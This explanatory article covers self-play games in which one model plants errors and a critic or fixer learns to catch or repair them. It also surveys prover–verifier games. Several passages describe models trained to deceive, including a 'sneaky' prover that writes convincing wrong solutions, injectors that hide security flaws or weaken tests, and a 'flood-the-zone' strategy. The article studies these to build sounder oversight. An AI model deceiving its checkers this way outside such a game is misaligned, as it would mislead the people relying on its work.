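# Training critic models by self-play against models that plant errors

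## What the game is and why it is played

A critic is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that examines another model's work and reports the mistakes in it. The work may be a computer program, a proof or a worked answer to an exam question. One way to train a critic is to pay people to mark errors and then teach the model to reproduce their marks. Another way is a game between two models, which needs few or no human marks. One model, the *injector*, takes a piece of correct work and plants an error in it. The second model is either a critic, which must report the error, or a *fixer*, which must repair it. An automatic procedure, the *validity check*, decides whether the planted change is an error, and training then adjusts one or both models according to the result. Research papers also use many other names for the injector, including "sneaky generator", "polluter" and "bug-injection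 agent".

Developers want critics because they train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that even seasoned experts will lose that ability as models improve. At OpenAI, they trained CriticGPT, which comments on code for human raters. On code with errors that an LLM had made in ordinary use, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with critics made fewer false reports than critics alone.

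Critics can also work without human involvement. A developer can use one to reward each step of a solution during training, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. For these jobs the critic is often a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores every step of a solution, while an ordinary grader checks only the final answer.

### Why labelled errors are scarce

A short program can check a final answer against an answer key, but the steps of a solution have no key, and wrong reasoning can still reach the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) saw no simple way to automate step labelling and relied on human labellers. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

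Fewer people are qualified to label harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators, most with advanced mathematical training, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. With three rounds of review, the work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports only about 90 hours for 864 proofs, or about six minutes each. Labelling time depends on how hard the proofs are and how closely people check them. For code, McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique, and they still caught fewer planted bugs than the LLM critics did.

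Labels also become outdated, because they record the mistakes of whichever model wrote the solutions. In PRM800K, that was a single model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, a paper on one of the games for mathematics, warn that such labels may not fit the errors of newer models. Pandit and colleagues report a result consistent with this. A PRM that scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, scored 37.3 on the same task in a newer benchmark with solutions from three leading models of 2025. The newer benchmark also has harder problems, so the drop can't be attributed to outdated labels alone.

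Deciding what counts as a wrong step is also difficult, and Chen and colleagues list it as a separate problem. When a step follows correctly from an earlier mistake, Pandit and colleagues label it incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first mistake, so the later step gets no label. Lightman's labellers could also mark a step "neutral" if it was technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

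Whoever plants an error already knows where it is, so nobody has to search for it to label it. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tested each bug against the current critic, with instructions to keep those it missed at least once in three tries. The planted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones and more severe on average, but they did not come from the natural distribution of model errors. The self-play games replace the contractor with a model, which makes planted errors cheap to produce, but how closely they resemble real ones remains an open question.

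### One round of the game

In a small example problem, a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 70 and packs the rest in bags of two. How many bags are there? A correct solution has three steps: 12 × 8 = 96 rolls, 96 − 70 = 26 left over, 26 ÷ 2 = 13 bags.

The injector receives the problem and the correct solution so far, and rewrites the second step as "96 − 70 = 36". The simplest way to check the change is to continue the solution from the altered step and compare the answer with the key. Here the answer is now 18, and the key has 13. Chen and colleagues repeat this test by having a separate LLM finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. The alteration counts as a *valid error* only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. Games for code use unit tests, small programs that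 check whether a larger program behaves as it should. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid bug as a program that runs and fails at least one test.

The check matters because injectors often fail to introduce an error. The injector might have written "taking 70 from 96 leaves 26", which rewords the step but leaves it true. If that sentence were labeled as an error in the training data, the critic would learn to reject correct work.

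After the check, the critic reads the problem, the first step and the new second step, and outputs a verdict. The verdict and the result of the check determine each player's reward, and training then updates the models' weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. A *round* consists of playing many such games, collecting the outcomes and updating one or both players.

The rewards below are those of Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied to the baker.

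| Injector's step | Critic's verdict | Injector's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "96 − 70 = 36" (real error) | correct: error missed | +1 | −1 |
| "96 − 70 = 36" (real error) | incorrect: error caught | 0 | +1 |
| "taking 70 from 96 leaves 26" (failed corruption) | correct: sound step accepted | −1 | +1 |
| "taking 70 from 96 leaves 26" (failed corruption) | incorrect: false alarm | −1 | −1 |

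The injector's *win rate* is the share of valid errors that the critic misses. In games with a fixer, the counterpart is the *solve rate*, the share of attempts in which the fixer repairs a given bug.

The scores in the table let a critic do well without reading the steps. Whatever the verdict, the injector scores higher for a real error (0 or +1) than for a failed one (−1), so a competent injector will produce real errors nearly every time. A critic that labels every step incorrect will then score +1 nearly every time. Juneja and colleagues prevent this by drawing half of the critic's training examples from untouched correct steps. A critic that rejects everything then gains 1 on one half and loses 1 on the other, for an average of zero, and it can do better only if its verdict depends on the step. Chen and colleagues also mix in correct steps.

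### Judging, locating and repairing

The second player can face three tasks. Judging means deciding whether the baker's solution contains an error, locating means pointing to the second step, and repairing means producing a solution that ends in 13 bags. A player that succeeds at one task may still fail at another. For example, it could reach 13 by solving the problem from scratch, without finding the mistake.

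Pandit and colleagues tested whether critics could tell if a whole solution was sound and whether they could find the first wrong step, using the same solutions for both tasks. GPT-5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct items and on faulty ones, was 89.7 for judging the whole solution and 70.6 for finding the step. The smaller gpt-oss-20B fell from 83.9 to 46.1. Some of the drop is expected because a guess between two verdicts is right far more often than a guess among a dozen steps. Giving models a reference solution does not necessarily remove the difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) studies models that have this help when looking for the first error in a student's solution, and its full title adds "even when allowed to peek".

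An earlier experiment by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found a gap between models' ability to locate mistakes and their ability to repair them. The best model they tested, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of reasoning traces, averaged over five kinds of task. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, the models' answers improved on all five. Those models have long been superseded, but coding agents of 2026 show a related weakness. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Active-SWE*, gave agents real software repositories and a list of files to inspect, without the usual bug report. They scored locating by comparing the agents' edits with the developers' own fix, and repairing by running tests. Most of the leading agents did poorly on both. Every task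 contains at least one known bug, so the experiment does not test whether agents can judge when to leave clean files alone.

The distinction matters for the games in code because most recent versions train a fixer. In the game of Choi and colleagues, the fixer receives the task, the faulty program and the output of the failing tests, so it knows that a bug exists and often has a good clue to where. Choi and colleagues found that repair works better with this test output than without it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the injector weakens the repository's tests to hide its bug, and the fixer sees those changes in reverse, as a description of what the code should do. A rising solve rate in either game is direct evidence of skill at repairing known bugs, but only indirect evidence of skill at detection, which in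 practice means noticing a fault in code that passes its tests. Repair requires some locating, so part of the skill may carry over to detection, but the solve rate doesn't measure how much.

### Rewards, self-play and equilibrium

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model from a score and needs no model answer to copy. The model produces several outputs, each output earns a reward, and the update raises the probability of those that did better than average. Choi and colleagues use a common version, GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt $k$ earns reward $R_k$, its weight in the update is

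$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a fixer tries a bug four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success gets a positive weight three times the size of each failure's negative one. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every weight is zero and the bug teaches the fixer nothing. This is one reason why Choi and colleagues reward the injector for bugs of middling difficulty.

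*Self-play* means training an agent against itself or earlier versions of itself, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) defines it; the method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In error-planting games, unlike chess, the two sides have different jobs. Wei and colleagues and Choi and colleagues use one set of weights for both sides, with a different prompt for each role. So does *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), in which one model corrupts a stretch of its own reasoning and then learns to recover from the damage. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tune two copies of one base model separately, and Juneja and colleagues also keep separate weights for each player. Error-planting games also differ from Go in how the winner is decided, since they rely on the validity check, which can be wrong, rather than on the rules of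 the game.

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The game of Chen and colleagues is zero-sum once a planted step has passed the check, since the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. In a *general-sum* game, the rewards need not add up to zero. Juneja and colleagues' game is general-sum, since the two players' rewards add up to 0, 1, 0 and −2 in the four rows of the table above. Repair games are also general-sum, and both players can gain at once. If the fixer repairs a bug in some attempts but not in others, the injector can get its full reward while the fixer is rewarded for the successful repairs.

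A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The hole in the payoff table is one example. An injector that always plants real errors and a critic that always answers "incorrect" are in equilibrium, because the injector's payoff would drop from 0 to −1 if it failed to plant an error, and the critic's would drop from +1 to −1 if it accepted. An equilibrium can therefore be stable but useless, and whether it rewards a discerning critic depends on the mixture of examples. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even when one exists. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one, but they do not claim to have found it.

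### What "without human labels" means

Papers in this field often advertise training without human labels or manual annotation. They mean only that nobody marks individual errors during the game, because the verdicts come from the validity check. People still provide many other inputs to the training.

Chen and colleagues train the first injector on pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, with GPT-4 writing out how one step turns into the other. They also use PRM800K's labels to select about 21,800 good critiques for the first critic. Juneja and colleagues start with the human-written solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The injector corrupts correct steps from these solutions, and an algorithm checks the result against them. Choi and colleagues use tasks that each come with a specification, unit tests and a correct program. Their improved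 method adds 900 reference bugs, half of which human annotators planted or edited.

Wei and colleagues go furthest in removing human help. Their system receives only a ready-to-run software repository, with no bug reports or test commands, so the model must work out how to run the tests. But people wrote the repositories and most of the tests inside them, and the validity check relies on those tests. Wei and colleagues defend this dependence by arguing that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language and still learn nothing about what real codebases contain.

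Researchers still use human labels after training to check whether a critic has improved. Chen and colleagues test theirs on ProcessBench, PRM800K and DeltaBench, three benchmarks in which people marked the errors.

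## BugLab and Break-It-Fix-It: early bug-planting games for code

Mutation testing, which is older than language models, judges a test suite by making small changes to a program and counting how many of them the tests catch. Researchers later trained neural networks to find bugs in randomly changed programs, but the networks handled random bugs far better than real ones. Two groups tried to close this gap by training the injector, which plants the bugs, as well as the critic, which finds them. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, built BugLab, whose injector learns to plant bugs that the critic misses. Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, trained an injector to imitate the errors that programmers make. Both systems used small networks and have since been replaced by games between large language models. The two approaches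 differ on whether a planted bug is useful because it is hard to find or because it is realistic, and that disagreement continues.

### BugLab's injector and critic

BugLab works on single Python functions. Its injector picks a place in the function and applies one of a fixed set of rewrites there, rather than writing new code. It can replace one variable with another, swap two arguments in a call, change an operator (`<` to `>`, say), or change a literal value such as `0` to `1` or `True` to `False`. The critic sees only the rewritten function and must both locate the bug and choose the rewrite that fixes it.

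A function that returns `trays * per_tray - sold` gives 26 for the baker's rolls. The injector could change the minus to a plus, which gives 166, or replace `sold` with `trays`, which gives 84. On average, a function in one of BugLab's test sets has 130 such possible rewrites.

Ideally the critic would train on the hardest rewrite of every function. Finding it would mean trying them all, so the injector learns to guess it:

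$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{\langle \ell,\rho\rangle\sim S_\phi(s)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{D_\theta}\big(s[\rho]_\ell,\,\langle \ell,\rho^{-1}\rangle\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a function from the code collection $C$, and the injector $S_\phi$ samples a location $\ell$ and a rewrite $\rho$. The critic $D_\theta$ sees the rewritten function $s[\rho]_\ell$ and should answer with the location and the reverse rewrite $\rho^{-1}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the critic gives that answer a low probability. Training adjusts the critic's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss and the injector's weights $\phi$ to raise it.

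The choice of a rewrite is discrete, so no gradient can flow from the critic's loss back to the injector, and the two models train in alternation. For each function, the injector samples five rewrites and the critic trains on them. The injector then trains to pick the rewrite on which the updated critic has the highest loss. If the critic gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for the changed minus sign and 0.3 for the misplaced variable, the injector learns to favor misplaced variables. In practice, the two models train in parallel, and each draws its examples from a pool that the other keeps refilling.

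The critic can also answer "NoBug", which BugLab treats as one more location in the function. Every batch of rewrites includes the unchanged function, for which NoBug is the right answer. Without this option, the critic could assume that every function had a bug and would only have to find the most suspicious place.

### Results on real bugs

To test the critic, Allamanis and colleagues collected 2,374 real bugs from the revision histories of Python packages. The table gives the results for the better of their two models, a graph neural network. A full repair means the critic found both the right location and the right rewrite. The last column gives the share of functions that the critic judges bug-free after the developers have fixed them.

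| Training | Full repair, random bugs | Full repair, real bugs | Fixed code passed as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Fresh random bugs throughout | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Trained injector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Trained injector, more varied code | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

Training the injector made almost no difference on random bugs and added three points on real ones. It also reduced the share of sound functions that the critic passed from 47.5% to 32.9%. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so the critic ranked its warnings better but raised too many of them. The real bugs are also a favourable sample, because the researchers found them by searching for commits that matched BugLab's own rewrites, which excluded all other kinds of bug.

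Allamanis and colleagues ran their best model on the most downloaded Python packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings, of which 19 pointed to real bugs. They reported 11 of these bugs, and maintainers had accepted six fixes by the time of publication. The researchers call the false-positive rate of about 98% impractical.

The injector improved slowly. A fixed critic fully repaired 64.2% of the bugs from an injector half a day into training and 60.5% six days later. The mix of bugs also moved away from that of real bugs. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the injector's bugs, compared with 11.9% of real ones, and wrong literals made up 12.4%, compared with 3.7%. Wrong comparison operators were less than half as common as among real bugs. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the injector's bugs are hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

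### What fixed operators buy and cost

BugLab plants bugs using a fixed set of rewrites, so the record of which rewrite it applied and where serves as the critic's training label. It needs no unit tests and never has to run the function, so it can train on nearly any Python code. But the fixed set limits the variety of bugs, since one-token changes and swaps can't produce errors such as omitting a necessary check or misreading a specification.

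The label also rests on an assumption, that every rewrite creates a bug, and BugLab does not check it. One of the paper's own examples shows how it fails. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns the position of the text `y` inside `x`, counting from 0, or −1 if `y` does not occur. Suppose that a sound function contains

`if x.find(y) == -1:`

and the injector changes `==` to `<=`. If `y` is absent, the result is −1 and both conditions are true. If `y` is present, the result is 0 or more and both are false. No result below −1 exists, so the two versions behave identically on every pair of texts. The training example nevertheless carries the label "bug at this operator, change it back to `==`", and a critic that answers NoBug, which is correct, incurs a loss. Allamanis and colleagues saw the consequence in their inspection: the trained critic often advised programmers to replace `x.find(y) <= -1` with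 `x.find(y) == -1`. It made the same sort of mistake with two variables that refer to one object, where exchanging the names has no effect.

The training rule may make this worse. A harmless rewrite behaves the same as sound code, so the critic's loss on it tends to stay high, and the injector is trained to produce a high loss. Literals cause a related problem. Many of them are settings, such as the number of times a program retries a network request, and changing 1 to 2 alters the behaviour without making it wrong. Most of the false alarms concerned literals, and the researchers suspect that many of the injector's literal changes were of this kind.

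Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. The last row of the table comes from a version that varies the training code with rewrites meant to be harmless, such as renaming a variable or turning `a < b` into `b > a`. If `a` and `b` are function calls, the second rewrite runs them in the opposite order, which can change what the program does.

### Break-It-Fix-It

Yasunaga and Liang worked on code that a parser or compiler rejects, so a machine can already detect the errors. They call the parser a "critic", but it checks whether code is valid. The second player only repairs code, and its input is always known to be broken.

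Their starting point was that random damage differs from human mistakes. Deleting a random token drops parentheses anywhere, while programmers lose them about ten times as often inside nested expressions. Indentation errors often require a matched pair of insertions or deletions, which random edits almost never produce. The system therefore starts with a fixer trained on random damage and repeats four steps:

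1. The fixer tries to repair real broken code, and the system keeps the attempts that the parser accepts.
2. The injector trains on these pairs in reverse, from repaired code to the programmer's original broken code.
3. The injector damages a large stock of sound code, and the system keeps the results that the parser rejects.
4. The fixer trains on the pairs from both sources.

The second step makes the planted errors realistic. The injector trains on mistakes that people made, so it learns to drop parentheses where people drop them. It gets no reward for defeating the fixer, and in that sense the two players cooperate. The loop resembles backtranslation, a machine translation technique in which one model produces rough source sentences for another to learn from, but it adds a parser to filter out failed repairs and code the injector failed to break.

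The main test of Break-It-Fix-It used Python snippets from GitHub, including 23,000 broken ones for training and 15,000 for evaluation. A repair counted if it parsed and changed fewer than five tokens, so the fixer couldn't pass by rewriting the snippet. The initial fixer repaired 62.0% of the evaluation snippets. After two rounds, the rate rose to 90.5% overall, and from 39.4% to 85.9% for indentation errors. On DeepFix, a collection of students' C programs that fail to compile, the system repaired 71.7%, compared with 66.1% for the best earlier fixer.

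Most of this gain came from the real broken code, not the injector. A version without an injector, trained only on its own successful repairs, reached 88.6% on the Python test. The injector mattered more when real errors were scarce. With a tenth of the broken snippets, the full system reached 86.7% and the version without an injector 78.5%. Further training on random damage alone left the fixer at about 63%. Removing the parser's filter from the full system lowered its score by 6.5 points.

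A parser accepts any program with correct syntax, even if its result is wrong. It accepts the baker's function with a plus in place of the minus, so the method as published can't train a model to detect such an error. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised Learning for Program Repair and Grammatical Error Correction*, Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang applied the loop to English grammar, which has no compiler, and used a pretrained language model as the judge. They report improvements over existing systems on several benchmarks.

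### Free-form bugs and unit tests

Later systems for code also ran tests. *SelfAPR* (2022) trains on planted bugs together with the diagnostics from test runs, and uses BugLab's rewrite rules, rebuilt for Java, as a baseline. In current games, an LLM edits the program freely instead of applying fixed operators, and unit tests check whether the edit broke anything. A harmless change such as the one to `x.find(y)` fails no test, so it never enters the training data as a bug. Choi and colleagues point out that fixed operators limit the variety of bugs, but they also say these operators help keep planted bugs from drifting away from real ones.

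The injectors are now LLMs trained by reinforcement learning. *SWE-growth* (2026), one of the newest such systems, adds a teacher model that attempts the same bugs as the fixer. In one example from React Redux, a JavaScript library, the fixer succeeded in two of four attempts on both the untrained injector's bug and the trained injector's bug. The teacher succeeded once in four attempts on the first bug and all four times on the second, which gave the fixer better solutions to learn from.

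Most of them, like the game of Wei and colleagues, train a fixer that can use the tests. Fewer have taken up BugLab's harder task of finding a fault that no test reveals.

### Detecting a bug without a failing test

Some recent games withhold the failing test from the critic but give it other help. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025), the injector rewrites a program and supplies an input on which the two versions give different outputs. The validity check runs both versions on that input. The critic receives both programs and must find such an input itself, so it knows that a difference exists and has the original for comparison. After one round of training, a critic based on GPT-4o-mini solved 91.67% of the puzzles made from unseen programs, up from 88.37%. Accuracy on PySecDB, a set of Python code changes used to test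 transfer to real security flaws, rose only from 82.43% to 82.51%.

The same project had a problem similar to BugLab's false labels. An early version of its check compared outputs by object identity instead of by value. In Python, two separately built lists `[1, 2]` are equal in value but are different objects, so the check could report a difference where there was none. A critic based on another model, GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the resulting data. It seemed to improve on a puzzle benchmark about swapped function names, scoring 7.40% against the untrained model's 2.80%, but it did worse at spotting security fixes, scoring 80.5% against 83.2%. After the researchers fixed the check and retrained the critic, the gain on the puzzles disappeared (2.50%).

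Poon and Miceli Barone (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, use harmless rewrites deliberately. In half of their games, the injector must write a program that behaves exactly like the original and prove that it does, and a proof checker for Haskell verifies the proof. The critic sees both programs and judges whether they are equivalent. This gives harmless rewrites a reliable label, which BugLab lacked, but only where a proof is feasible. For languages such as Python, current tools can prove only trivial cases. The critic's accuracy on unseen programs rose only from 88.24% to 88.79%, but it gained up to 13.3 points on EquiBench, a benchmark of program pairs in other languages.

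A critic can also prove that a program is faulty by writing a test that the program fails. *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for writing such a test, consisting of an input and its correct output, for a given faulty program. The best model succeeded in 36.99% of cases, compared with 16.24% for an earlier system trained on fixed examples. The adversary is a prompted LLM that does not learn. The system samples the LLM's ordinary attempts at each problem and keeps wrong programs that pass the critic's current test. Every training program is faulty, so the critic gets no practice accepting correct code.

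*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from AWS, describes the strongest game that asks for a plain verdict. The game starts from a patch that adds a feature to a real application. The injector edits the patch to hide a given type of security weakness at a site where an attack is already known to work. In 30% of games it must instead make a harmless edit of similar size, so the critic can't succeed by recognising model-written changes. The validity check builds the application, runs its tests and launches the attack. A vulnerable patch counts only if it completes its task, passes the tests and lets the attack succeed, so the critic never has a failing test to go on. In the simpler version, the critic judges the patch. In the larger version, it searches the repository and must also say where the attacker's input enters and where it does harm.

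The injector's reward in the simpler version is

$$R_{\text{red}} = F\,(1 - q_B),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the patch passes the validity check and 0 otherwise, and $q_B$ is the average confidence that four critics place in the correct label. If a vulnerable patch passes and the critics' confidences in "vulnerable" are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, then $q_B$ is 0.45 and the injector earns 0.55. On a harmless patch the same formula pays for false alarms, so the injector also learns to write sound code that looks dangerous. The critic's reward gives clean and vulnerable patches equal weight and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm, which makes it unprofitable to call everything vulnerable.

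Each side has four players, because Pahwa and colleagues found that a single pair settles on one strategy and stops learning. Training compares a player's reward with a teammate's in an identical game, so the player is not penalized for a hard task. Every fifty rounds the system replaces the weakest player with a variation on stronger ones.

On four applications not used in training, the trained critic, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, where guessing gives 50%. That is 5.5 points above the same kind of model trained on labelled security data and 4.4 points above Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model with no special training for the task. The critic led Opus by 15.8 points on the application used in training, so much of what it learned did not carry over. The larger version, with 9 billion parameters, was tested on 172 published vulnerabilities from VulnGym,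 a benchmark kept out of training. It found 23 of them, compared with 10 for a model trained on labelled examples and 7 for the untrained model.

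## Prover–verifier games: wrong solutions written to look right

The injector alters a working program in BugLab and the games that followed it, but in a *prover–verifier game* it writes a whole wrong solution and is rewarded when the critic accepts it. The idea comes from complexity theory, which treats a proof as an exchange between a powerful *prover*, which may be dishonest, and a weaker *verifier*, which must decide whether to believe it. The verifier is a critic, and the prover is an injector whenever it argues for a wrong answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained small neural networks to play both roles on toy problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the game to language models and school mathematics. The models in both papers are now several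 generations old.

### Why the order of play matters

In the game of Anil and colleagues, a prover tries to convince a critic that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The critic's loss is $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, which trains it to answer correctly. The prover's loss is $-\log p(\text{yes})$, whatever the correct answer is. Both players therefore gain from a convincing argument when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the critic. They want an outcome that is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince the critic of a true yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

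Whether the players end up there depends on who chooses a strategy first, that is, whose network weights are fixed first. The paper's smallest example illustrates this. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The critic can't see the bit and has to guess it from the prover's message. The prover sees the bit and gains when the critic guesses 1. It can send either the bit's true value or a blank. The message "1" therefore works like a valid proof, which exists only for a true statement.

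In the good outcome, the critic guesses 1 only when it receives "1", and the prover sends "1" whenever it can. The critic is then always right, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which the prover always sends a blank and the critic gives 1 a probability of one half whatever message arrives. Neither player gains by changing alone. If the prover starts sending "1", the critic still answers one half, and if the critic starts treating "1" as reliable, that message never arrives. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, since both players must adopt a useful protocol together.

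If the prover has to choose first, the bad outcome becomes the prover's best choice. The critic will adapt to whatever the prover does, and the prover's average loss depends on how much its messages reveal:

- If it always sends a blank, the critic answers one half and the prover's loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.
- If it sends "1" for half of the 1-bits and a blank otherwise, a quarter of the games bring a "1" and cost it nothing. In the other three quarters the critic sees a blank, and only a third of the blanks now come from a 1-bit. The prover's loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
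- If it sends "1" for every 1-bit, a blank always means 0. The critic gives 1 a probability of zero on those games, and the loss is infinite.

The prover does best by hiding everything, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

If the critic chooses first, it can commit to guessing 1 only when the message is "1". The prover's best reply is then to send "1" whenever it can, which brings the critic's loss to zero. An equilibrium in which one player commits and the other responds is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings of the critic's choice, the prover's choice and the moment when the question becomes known. Reaching an equilibrium is equivalent to having a complete and sound protocol only in the two orderings that start with the critic's choice.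 If the critic knows the question when it chooses, it can commit to the right answer and never learn to check an argument.

Working out how a prover would respond to every change in the critic takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation in their experiments. For the one-bit game, they prove that ordinary gradient descent on both players reaches the good outcome even though the bad equilibrium exists, provided that the prover starts with some chance of sending each possible message. They give no such proof for harder games.

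A critic's accuracy during training can be misleading, because the critic may have learned to spot a habit of the prover that goes with wrong answers, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". To test for this, they froze the trained critic and kept optimising either the prover or the messages to get a yes from it. In one task, the critic saw only part of a 10 × 10 image and had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in it, and the prover's message told it where to look. Against directly optimised messages, 99% of the critic's yes verdicts were right, compared with 0% for a critic that had trained only with a cooperative prover.

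### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted models to write solutions that people can check easily, a property they call *legibility*. They used a critic much smaller than the prover as a stand-in for a human reader. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the critic in the main experiment was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers.

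One large model plays two roles, with a different prompt for each. It should write solutions that the critic accepts, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role, where it acts as the injector. The sneaky prompt presents the deception as a study aid and instructs the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

The validity check compares only the final answer with the key, so a solution to the baker's problem that reaches 13 through a faulty step passes as correct. The critic outputs a single score $V$ for the whole solution, which does not show where an error lies. SPC, a later game by Chen and colleagues, applies the contest to individual steps instead of whole solutions.

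The critic trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right ($z^+$) and one wrong ($z^-$). Apart from a small term that keeps scores near zero, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(z^+) - V(z^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the right solution scores two points above the wrong one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is 2.13.

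The model writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. The prover's reward for each solution depends on $V'$, the solution's score minus the batch average. If the score is below average, the reward is −1. If the score is above average, the reward is $+V'$ when the answer suits the role and $-V'$ when it doesn't. The table applies this to four invented solutions to the baker's problem with an average score of 0.5.

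| Final answer | Critic's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 13 (right) | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 18 (wrong) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 13 (right) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows depart from the theory, which requires every solution that fits its role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. An injector loses 1 for an unconvincing wrong solution but only 0.5 for a mildly convincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put persuasiveness first because the variant that follows the theory trained worse. That variant gives a fixed −2 to any solution that doesn't fit its role and the critic's score to any other.

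They attribute the difference to a stylistic tell. Under the stricter reward, the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so a critic could sort right solutions from wrong ones by recognising which role wrote them, without learning any mathematics. To measure this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, it separated the roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance throughout the last. With the stricter reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. The same danger exists in any game where the injector writes all the wrong examples and another source supplies the right ones.

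In each round the critic trains first, and then the prover trains against it by reinforcement learning. Both restart from their original weights, but the critic's training data carries over. It mixes solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Solutions that fooled the critic in one round can therefore become training examples in the next. Training on past provers' solutions also guards against cycling. Anil and colleagues recommend this order of play, in which the critic commits before the prover responds, and Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their own game. The theorem assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and they don't claim that training reaches the equilibrium.

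### How robust the critic became

During training, the injector needed more steps each round to find wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. This is weak evidence on its own, since the two roles share weights and might hinder each other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained fresh attackers, with no helpful role, against the critics from five rounds. They used three rewards, including one that depended only on persuading the critic. With either of the other two, which were role-based, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the critic scored them as highly as the helpful prover's.

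A critic with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks after the first round of training, for the full 8,000 steps that the attacks ran. A critic with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of them until the fifth round. The critic also got better at picking a right solution from a pool that was half right and half wrong, which is close to how a developer would use it.

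Training worked poorly when the critic was either much smaller than the prover or the same size. With a critic that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote weak, rambling solutions. With a critic as large as the prover, the critic stopped becoming more robust from round to round, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover of equal size can predict the critic's mistakes too easily, but say that poorly tuned settings might explain both failures. If their suspicion is right, the same problem could affect games that use one set of weights for both sides, since the injector and its opponent are always the same size.

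### How people judged the solutions

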